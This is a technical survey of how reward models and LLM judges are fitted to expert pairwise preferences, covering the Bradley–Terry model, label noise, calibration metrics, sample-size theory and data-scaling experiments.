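# Calibrating automated evaluators against expert pairwise preferences: how much data it takes, how fine-tuning overfits, and how calibration is checked

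## How an evaluator is fitted to expert comparisons

An automated evaluator is a model that judges the work of other models in place of a person. Developers use evaluators to rank AI systems, to pick the best of several answers, and to supply the score that a model is trained to increase. An evaluator that gives each output a single number is called a reward model, and a language model that states its verdict in words ("A is better") is called a judge. To fit either kind to expert preferences, developers recruit experts, meaning annotators with professional or research training in the field of the task. They show an expert two outputs for the same task and record which one the expert prefers. Each record is called a comparison. Developers then adjust the evaluator until its choices resemble the experts' choices.

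Physicists look for crystals with flat electronic bands, which strengthen the interactions between electrons and can come with magnetism or superconductivity. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) had a hand-written formula for flatness and asked ten researchers to judge 200 pairs of band diagrams by eye. Excluding ties, the majority agreed with the formula on 83% of the pairs. Where the researchers disagreed with the formula, they agreed with one another more than independent mistakes would explain. They were applying a shared standard that nobody had written down, and the team fitted a reward model to a larger set of such choices to capture it.

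### Why experts compare instead of scoring

People who score outputs from 1 to 10 use the scale differently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that these differences persist even after careful training, and that one person's scale varies from day to day. Comparing two outputs requires no shared scale. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that choosing the better of two chatbot dialogues is a local judgement, so it doesn't require consistency across the whole set. The experts who compared dialogues for that paper reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83 out of a possible 1.

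Asking people to compare two items directly can be more accurate than deriving the comparison from their scores, even though scores between 0 and 100 carry far more information and can be sorted to produce comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods in seven online experiments of 100 people each. Everyone in an experiment faced the same set of questions, such as the distances between pairs of cities or the ages of people in photographs, but each participant was randomly asked either to give numbers or to choose which of two was larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. For city distances, the converted comparisons were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. For ages, the figures were 17% and 13%. Direct comparisons did better in all seven experiments, though by only two points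 for rating advertising taglines. They were also quicker, partly because one choice replaces two numbers.

People evidently do not compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. Still, Shah and colleagues do not recommend comparisons in every case. In their analysis, the error of the final estimates shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and direct scores as judgements accumulate. The better method therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is, and they advise measuring that on a small sample first.

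*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing comparisons against ratings with expert judges. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, both rated and compared the same 150 works. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they came from ratings (0.697). The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found the same pattern with eight annotators.

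### What an expert adds

Crowd workers, recruited online for small paid tasks, are cheaper and easier to find than experts. But *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports evidence that they tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. This matters more as models improve, because fluent prose no longer separates good answers from bad ones. In machine translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that professional translators and crowd workers ranked the competing systems quite differently.

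*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives a sharper example. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert called the replies dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in them, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

An expert's label can still be wrong, though. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The study used only ten texts of each kind, so the exact figures are unreliable. The direction is as expected, however, and it means that a single expert's verdict on a hard case is fairly weak evidence.

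### From tasks to verdicts

The developer starts with a sample of tasks, ideally drawn from those the evaluator will later judge, and produces two outputs for each. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence* (a different Zhao), notes that if every rejected output is plainly bad, the evaluator may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle truthfulness. If the two outputs are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that outputs from the model family being trained work better than outputs from a mix of popular models, since each family has its own patterns. Pairs can also contain clues that give away the answer. In a side study on whether a crystal can be made in the laboratory, Okabe and colleagues paired only crystals with the same number of atoms, to rule out size as a clue.

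The expert should not know which system produced which output, and the left-right order should be random. Otherwise, if one system's output always appears on the left, an expert who slightly favours left-hand answers will seem to prefer that system. When Okabe and colleagues compared their finished crystal generator with the original, the rater (one of the study's authors) saw each pair in random order without knowing the source, and some pairs were repeated without warning to check the rater's consistency. Blinding does not remove the influence of an output's surface features. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words among the features that can sway annotators, often without being mentioned in their instructions.

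Experts then give a verdict on each pair. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no middle and forces a choice. Most teams later discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Ties are harder to handle. In the flat-band study, ten researchers cast 2,000 votes on their shared 200 pairs, and about one in five was a tie. Dropping ties is simple, but it changes what later percentages mean. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) lets annotators choose a tie but computes agreement only on the untied items, so its figure describes only the pairs that people could tell apart. Zhao and colleagues instead fit a variant of the usual model with a third outcome for ties.

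The last step is to fit the evaluator on one part of the data and test it on another. For fitting, Okabe and colleagues had 3,504 decisive votes on 2,953 pairs, most of which had a single vote. They checked part of this set for quality and removed one expert whose agreement with the others fell below 75%. They then divided the pairs into five groups, keeping all votes on the same pair in the same group, and fitted on four groups and tested on the fifth. Their reward model reproduced its training comparisons almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them did not show how well it would predict new ones.

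### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting an evaluator to expert comparisons requires a model of how choices relate to scores. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each item has a hidden value, that people perceive it with some random error, and that they choose whichever item seems higher at that moment. Ernst Zermelo used a closely related idea in 1929 to rank chess players from their games, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the model its standard form in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the work from there to the pipeline that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 for learning a reward from human choices, and then to the language models trained with it from 2022. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still treats that pipeline as the standard one.

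The Bradley–Terry model gives output A a score r_A and output B a score r_B, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The function on the right is the logistic curve, which turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this formula follows if the noisy difference between two perceived qualities has a logistic distribution with unit scale. Thurstone's model uses a normal distribution for that difference instead.

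If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 5 to both scores, so that A has 6 and B has 5, leaves the gap at 1 and the probability at 73%, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets of scores.

Zhao's monograph proves a slightly stronger version, in which the added constant can differ from task to task. A 6 on a physics question therefore can't be compared with a 5 on a legal brief, and a high score shows only that an output would probably beat a lower-scoring one on the same task, not that it is good. An absolute scale has to come from outside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely as anchors, and mapped the comparison scores onto the 1-to-5 rating scale with a two-parameter curve. When they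 removed the anchors, the average difference between two reasonable ways of fitting the same comparisons rose from 0.157 points to 0.282.

To fit the scores, the developer picks the ones that make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as making the following loss small, on average, over all comparisons:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ).

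If the evaluator scores the expert's chosen output 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point lower. The strength of the push to widen the gap equals the probability the evaluator gave to the output the expert rejected, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the last. Training therefore adjusts the evaluator most on comparisons where it disagrees with the expert, which is useful unless the expert chose the wrong output by mistake.

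Okabe and colleagues account for wrong clicks in their model. If a share ε of recorded preferences is reversed by mistake (the flip rate) and the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the chance of seeing that record is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With a flip rate of 5%, the 73% above becomes 71%, and the probability cannot exceed 95% however large the gap in scores, so a single bad label cannot move the scores very far. They estimated a flip rate of about 5% for their own training votes.

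*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who the annotator is. It says these assumptions often fail in practice, and a developer can test some of them. If experts prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and, under the model, experts should prefer A to C 88% of the time. An expert who judges one pair on correctness and the next on clarity can easily depart from this pattern. To account for differences between annotators, *To Go Far, Go Together* fits a separate reward model to each user, which avoids assuming that everyone shares one set of scores but leaves each model with less data.

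### What the fitting changes

The most direct option is to train a reward model's weights. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and trains on the loss above. Lambert notes that developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The same method works outside language. The flat-band reward model is a copy of a pretrained crystal-generating network that outputs a single number.

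A developer can also train a judge's weights so that its written verdicts match the expert's. A judge can give reasons before its verdict, unlike an evaluator that outputs only a score. Getting a probability from the judge takes an extra step, such as comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B", or counting verdicts over repeated runs.

The developer can instead freeze the judge's weights and fit something smaller, such as the prompt, a rubric (a written list of criteria that the judge applies) or a rescaling of the scores. A widely copied prompt for comparing chatbot answers, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to ignore the answers' length and order and the assistants' names, and to finish with A, B or a tie. After freezing their reward model, Okabe and colleagues used held-out comparisons to refit the factor that converts a score gap into odds. With a gap of 1,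 the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 73% if the factor is 1, 62% if it is one half and 88% if it is 2.

A positive factor of this kind never changes which output scores higher, so it can correct an evaluator's overconfidence but not its errors in ranking outputs.

### Two senses of calibration

"Calibrated" can therefore mean two things. An evaluator has agreement calibration if it picks the output that experts pick. It has probability calibration if its stated confidence is accurate. For example, among pairs where it gives one output a 70% chance of being preferred, experts choose that output 70% of the time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the traditional illustration of a weather forecaster who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

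Suppose three evaluators are tested on 100 held-out comparisons, which are expert judgements not used to fit, tune or select any of them. The comparisons are in random order, and the experts chose the left-hand output in 50. The first evaluator, which is overconfident, also picks left 50 times and matches the experts on 80 pairs, but assigns 99% confidence to every pick. The second, a measured evaluator, makes the same picks with 80% confidence. The third, a coin-flipper, always picks left with 50% confidence.

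| Evaluator | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 80% | 0.60 | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| Measured | 80% | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The overconfident evaluator has good agreement and bad probabilities. The coin-flipper has perfect probability calibration and is useless.

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the evaluator picks the expert's choice, here 80 out of 100. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible improvement over chance. If the evaluator and the expert each pick the left-hand option half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

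Kappa depends on how the categories are defined. Suppose every pair compares a new system with an old one, and experts prefer the new one 90% of the time. An evaluator that always picks the new system is 90% accurate. Its kappa is 0 if the categories are "new" and "old", because chance agreement is also 90%. If the categories are instead "left" and "right", with the order randomized, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is a misleadingly high 0.80.

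The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the pick matched the expert's and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The measured evaluator scores 0.04 on each of its 80 hits and 0.64 on each of its 20 misses, for an average of 0.16. Both wrong picks and wrong confidence raise the score, so it is the only column in the table where all three evaluators differ.

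Expected calibration error measures only how well confidence matches accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. The overconfident evaluator's predictions all fall in one bin, so its error is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions in five bins and gets 0.104. She warns that this number is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the bins. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give an error of 0.18, or 0.24 if a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into the upper bin instead of the lower.

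All four measures treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Pavlovic describes a stricter standard for cases where experts legitimately disagree: the evaluator's probability for each item should match the split among the people who judged it. If seven in ten experts prefer A, the evaluator should give A a probability of 70%, and 99% would be wrong even though most experts prefer A. Checking this takes many votes on every pair. The flat-band study collected ten votes each on only 200 pairs, while most of its nearly 3,000 training pairs had one.

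## What theory says about the number of comparisons

The number of comparisons needed varies by evaluator, but theory shows what it depends on and how strongly. For example, halving the gap in quality between two outputs quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which is better. Theory also shows that some errors remain no matter how much data is collected.

### What unlimited data would recover

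With unlimited comparisons, a developer would know exactly how often experts prefer each output in every pair that the data covers. Even then, one set of scores may not be able to reproduce all those frequencies. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between outputs A and B equals the log odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that suitable scores exist exactly when the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. For example, if A leads B by 1 in log odds and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2.

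When the condition holds, fitting a flexible enough evaluator to enough data recovers the true gaps. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that a developer can guarantee the condition by drawing the chosen and rejected outputs for a task independently of each other. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen outputs to its frequency among rejected ones. If someone wrote each better answer by editing the worse one, the two are not independent, so the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data.

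When the condition fails, the fit still settles on one set of scores, those whose probabilities come closest to the observed frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. In a simulation where the condition held, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. With preferences that no scores could reproduce, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

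The closest scores can put two outputs in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is the best of three outputs and C the worst. Experts cast 100 votes on each pair, preferring A to B 60 times, A to C 60 times and B to C 88 times, perhaps because C's flaw is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. The majority is right on every pair. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by total wins, so it puts B first, with 128 wins to A's 120. More votes in the same proportions would not help. If most of the votes compared A with B, the fit would get the order right, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developer chose.

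Real votes depart slightly from the condition. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers. Loops that no scores can represent accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). Pooling votes from many people and prompts can itself create loops, so the result may not hold for a panel of experts in one field.

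The Bradley–Terry assumption saves data, which is a good reason to keep it anyway. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares fitting one score per output with estimating every pair's preference separately. With K outputs and the same votes, the error bound for separate estimates is larger by a factor of order √K, because each output's score uses the votes from all K − 1 pairs that include it. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so separate estimates would need on the order of K times as many votes to reach the same bound.

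### Margin and connectivity

An evaluator ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the score gap is smaller than the true gap, which researchers call the margin. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* reports a simulation with 16 items in which spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, widened the narrowest gaps. This made the evaluator more accurate, especially when it had few comparisons to learn from.

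For a single pair, the requirement is simple to work out. If each expert independently picks the better output with probability p, the majority of n votes is right 95% of the time when

n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

(The 2.7 is 1.645 squared, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.) A pair that splits experts 70/30 needs about 15 votes, a 60/40 pair about 65, and a 55/45 pair about 270. Xing proves that no method can avoid this inverse-square growth.

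Wide margins make the order easier to learn, but not the size of the gap. On a lopsided pair nearly every vote is the same, so it takes many votes to tell a 95/5 split from a 98/2 split. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one vote carries about the gap is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a 95/5 pair. Easy pairs can therefore give good agreement calibration while leaving the evaluator's probabilities poorly determined.

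Connectivity describes how well the comparisons tie the outputs together. If experts compare A with B and C with D, and nothing links the two pairs, more votes on those pairs can't show whether A beats C. One link is enough in principle, but errors add up along a chain. If experts compare eight outputs of similar quality only with their neighbours in a row, the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of seven estimates. Spreading the same number of votes evenly over all 28 possible pairs estimates that gap as precisely as the row would with seven times as many votes.

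A reward model can also link outputs that nobody compared, because it scores similar outputs similarly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* extends the definition of connectivity to cover this. Any two scoring functions that the evaluator could learn have score gaps that differ by some amount on the training pairs and by some amount on the pairs that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first amount to the second. If it is close to zero, two evaluators can be almost indistinguishable on the training pairs and still disagree in use.

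The researchers computed both quantities for four public preference datasets. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety questions.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
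| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but does better than both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback does best, with fairly wide margins and fairly high connectivity. However, there are only four datasets, and they differ in other ways too. The more connected of the two safety datasets also does worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if connectivity were the explanation.

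### A bound for linear rewards

The standard bound applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of comparisons, and d is the number of features, each of which has one weight.
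- θ* is the list of true weights and θ̂ the list of fitted ones.
- Σ is a matrix built from the feature differences within the compared pairs. It turns the left-hand side into the root-mean-square error of the predicted score gaps on those pairs.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails.
- γ equals 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B the greatest length allowed for the weights. It shrinks as the largest possible score grows.
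- C is a fixed constant whose value the theorem does not give.

This version requires the comparisons to cover every direction in which the weights could differ. When each output has its own score, the comparisons must connect all the outputs, either directly or through other outputs.

The bound is useful for showing how the required number of comparisons scales. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many. The bound doesn't give a usable absolute number, because C is unknown and γ reflects the worst case. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the n in the bound by about 870, though most real pairs would be far from that extreme.

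The bound also concerns only the pairs in the data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) instead treat the outputs as a random sample, which is harder to analyse because pairs that share an output are not independent. Assuming normally distributed features, they show that about dN log³N / ε² comparisons among N outputs are enough to learn the weights, up to a common scale, to within ε, provided that N is at least of order d/ε². The condition on N suggests that repeatedly comparing the same few outputs is a poor substitute for adding new ones.

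The bound is hard to apply to a large neural network, mainly because the features are not fixed. Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer. If that layer takes in 4,096 numbers, d is 4,096. When training changes the whole network, the natural substitute for d is the total number of weights, which may be in the billions, and the bound then requires far more data than is needed in practice. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a network with 5.9 million weights that learned from comparisons among 80 images, which form at most 3,160 distinct pairs. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on a test set, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 92% of the time.

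*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves bounds that do not assume fixed features. The bounds balance the error from limited data against the error from a network too simple to represent the true reward, and they are tighter when few pairs have preferences split close to 50/50. But calculating the number of comparisons needed would require knowing how complex the experts' standard is, so measured learning curves are a better guide for a developer setting a budget.

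An evaluator with low average error can also misjudge outputs that appear in few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four outputs in which picking the highest-scoring one loses, on average, at least 0.1 points of true reward compared with picking the best one, for any number of comparisons. This matters most when developers optimise against the evaluator, because optimisation favours outputs that the evaluator overrates.

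### Which pairs to compare

Developers often build pairs by best-of-N sampling, in which they draw N answers to a task from a language model and pair the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the margins but weakens connectivity.

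Suppose answer A is at least as good as 90% of the model's answers and answer B is at least as good as 60%. In the simplest version of the analysis, where the rejected answer is an independent draw, each increase of 1 in N adds about log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to the fitted gap between them. The gap is 0 at N = 1, so it is roughly 0.4 at N = 2 and 6.1 at N = 16. As N grows, the best answers also appear in a larger share of the comparisons, and two middling answers are rarely compared.

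As the number of comparisons grows, wide margins matter less and connectivity matters more. In a simulation, larger N gave higher accuracy with little data, but N = 2 caught up at 8,192 comparisons and was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8 at 131,072. With answers to UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 did as well as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, and N = 2 never moved ahead.

That looks like a fourfold saving in labels, and Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are the bottleneck. This advice is doubtful for expert labels. A reward model picked the best answers in the UltraFeedback experiment. Pukdee and colleagues argue that a person could find the best of N with about log₂N comparisons, which would be four for N = 16. But four is the number of rounds in a 16-answer knockout tournament, which has 15 matches, so 2,048 tournaments would take 30,720 comparisons. The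 saving is real only if an expert can pick the best of 16 almost at a glance, which is plausible for images but not for legal briefs.

Best-of-N data also distorts the probabilities. A score gap of 6.1 corresponds to 99.8% confidence that A is better, even if only 70% of experts would prefer A to B. The sampling method determines the size of the gap, so a developer who wants calibrated probabilities has to rescale the scores afterwards using ordinary comparisons.

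The choice of where the answers come from can also widen particular margins. The gap between two answers grows faster with N if more of the model's answers fall between them in quality. To separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues suggest a source that produces many mediocre answers. In their safety experiment, drawing more low-scoring answers raised accuracy, while drawing more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

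### The cost of wrong labels

Mistaken labels make every preference look weaker than it is. If experts truly prefer A with probability ½ + g, a flip rate of ε turns the recorded share into ½ + (1 − 2ε)g. A 5% flip rate leaves 90% of the lead and a 20% flip rate leaves 60%. Since the votes needed grow with the inverse square of the lead, the requirement for near-even pairs goes up by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2ε)².

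This factor is 1.2 at a 5% flip rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper proves that the error is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), so keeping that bound constant as ε rises requires n to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

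Flipped labels increase the number of comparisons needed more for lopsided pairs if the developer wants to know the size of the gap. When experts prefer A 95% of the time and 5% of labels are flipped, half of the recorded votes for B are mistakes. The developer then needs 2.2 times as many comparisons as with error-free labels, instead of 1.2 times as many.

All of this assumes that mistakes are random. If tired experts keep choosing the more confident answer, their mistakes are systematic, and more labels only train the evaluator to do the same. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the outputs are close from pairs that are hard because an important difference is hidden. Both kinds can produce a 50/50 split, so developers can't tell them apart from the labels alone. In Xing's model, halving the attention that experts bring to a close call quadruples the number of votes needed. One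 careful reading may therefore be worth several quick ones, particularly for the subtle errors that developers hire experts to catch.

### One vote on many pairs, or many votes on few

It takes about 65 votes to determine which item experts prefer when they split 60/40 on a pair, but training an evaluator does not require determining this for any particular pair. The evaluator fits all the pairs with the same weights, so random mistakes on different pairs tend to cancel out. For training, one vote on each of many pairs is usually the better use of a budget.

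Suppose a task would need 1,000 error-free comparisons, and each expert independently reports the wrong verdict 20% of the time. With one vote per pair, the developer needs about 2,800 pairs and 2,800 votes. Taking the majority of three votes cuts the error rate to 10.4%, so the developer needs only about 1,600 pairs but 4,800 votes. This saves money only if preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a vote, which it might if each output takes a long computation to produce. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also favours labelling many examples once when examples are cheap and annotators are good enough.

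If a dataset has several votes per pair, the developer has to decide whether to train on all of them or only on the majority verdict. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simplified case with a linear model and independent annotators. If the model describes the voting correctly, nine votes per item are worth about nine times as much as one when the developer keeps them all, but only about three times as much after a majority vote. Majority labels also inflate the scores by roughly the square root of the number of votes, because the evaluator learns how often a panel's majority prefers A rather than how often a single expert does. With nine votes, a true score gap of 1 comes out near 3, so the evaluator gives a preference probability of 95% where 73% would be right.

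The case for keeping every vote is weaker if the model is wrong, for example because it ignores differences in annotators' reliability. Cheng and colleagues find that extra separate votes then stop improving the ranking, while majority labels keep improving it slowly. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) favours separate votes when labels are noisy or there are few annotators. It makes sense to store the individual votes in any case, since a developer can compute a majority from them later.

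Collecting many votes on few pairs is the right choice when the verdict on each pair matters in itself, as in a reference set of settled cases or a check of whether the evaluator's probabilities match the split among experts. That check is part of testing and has its own sample-size rules. Even ten votes per pair, the number in the flat-band study's shared set, do not reliably settle close cases. If experts split 60/40 on a pair, ten decisive votes give the right majority 63% of the time, a tie 20% and the wrong majority 17%.

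Collecting votes from more experts does not explain why they are split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50/50 result from anonymous forced choices is equally consistent with experts who are all unsure, two firm camps of equal size, and experts who all see a tie. Offering a tie option reveals the last of these. To separate unsure experts from firm camps, a developer has to show some experts the same pair twice. The disagreement is noise if experts contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, and lasting if they never contradict themselves. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without knowing who cast which vote, a developer cannot use a broad class of standard estimators to reliably measure how much preferences vary between annotators.

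Repeats also matter if the developer cares how strongly experts feel. Suppose a quarter of experts strongly prefer A, with a score gap of 5, and the rest slightly prefer B, with a gap of 1. A leads by 0.5 on average but wins only 45% of single votes, and recruiting more experts does not change that. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that repeated votes by the same person on the same task solve this problem. The number of repeats has to grow only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average score that the developer wants to detect. However, their proof assumes that repeats are independent, and an expert who remembers their first answer will probably give it again.

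## Experiments on how much data fine-tuning needs

The most direct way to measure how much data an evaluator needs is to train the same model on increasingly large sets of comparisons and measure its loss on unseen ones. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince et al., 2026) did this with an evaluator that scores web pages on six educational qualities, such as factual accuracy and suitability for primary schools. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, provided the labels by comparing short excerpts in both orders. The evaluator started as a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

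| Training pairs | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 0.264 |
| 200,000 | 0.245 |
| 300,000 | 0.245 |
| 400,000 | 0.244 |

Each doubling of the data cut the loss by 6% or 7% up to 200,000 pairs, but the next doubling cut it by less than half a percent. Diminishing returns usually set in more gradually, so something else probably stopped the improvement.

The model may have been too small. Switching to a newer model with 4 billion weights, while keeping the same 200,000 pairs, raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 89.5% to 91.7%, so the smaller model had not learned everything it could from the labels. Repetition is another possible cause. All the pairs came from a pool of 200,000 documents, so at 400,000 pairs each document appears about four times, and extra pairs mostly recombine texts the model has already seen. Finally, some of the loss can't be removed,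 because the labels are probabilities. Even a perfect prediction of a 70% label has a loss of 0.61.

The figure of 200,000 pairs therefore describes one small model, one pool of documents and one very consistent labeller.

### Where more data helps and where it doesn't

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked on a far larger scale, with about 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the reply with more net upvotes as the preferred one. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights, using each pair once, and tested them on comparisons from outside StackExchange.

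The effect of more data depended on the kind of test. On adversarial tests, where the worse answer read well but contained a planted error or missed the question, loss fell for all three models, by roughly the same percentage with each doubling of the data. On objective tests, where one answer is verifiably correct, the effect depended on model size. The 72B model improved on all six tests. The 7B model improved slightly at basic coding and following instructions but got worse on harder material such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 1.5B model improved on none of them.

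More data did not help any of the models on subjective tests, where the label is somebody's preference. Loss levelled off early and sometimes rose. The labels came from public votes on Chatbot Arena, from GPT-4, and from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several trained annotators judged each answer using written guidelines. HelpSteer2 is the closest of the three to an expert panel, so the lack of improvement there is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace expert labels with forum votes.

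Wang and colleagues suspected that style was responsible. Early in training, the model picked the preferred forum reply 82% of the time when it was the longer one and only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose, so the model was relying less on length. That would hurt it on tests whose labellers like long answers. To check, they added length and three kinds of formatting as predictors alongside the model's score. This changed the results considerably on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the 72B model now generally did better than the 7B model. But loss still did not fall with more data, and on HelpSteer2 the adjustment made almost no difference. Style partly explains how the two model sizes compared, but not why loss stayed flat, which Wang and colleagues call an open question.

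Overconfidence doesn't explain it either. If an evaluator's score gaps keep growing, its loss can rise even while its accuracy is stable. But the style analysis also refitted the scale of the scores, which would have corrected general overconfidence, and the trend stayed flat.

A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 63% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached 77% on the same voters' choices with an 8B model trained on better data. Unless some of the test pairs were also in the public datasets used to train the 8B model, an evaluator can score well above 63% despite the noise in the test labels.

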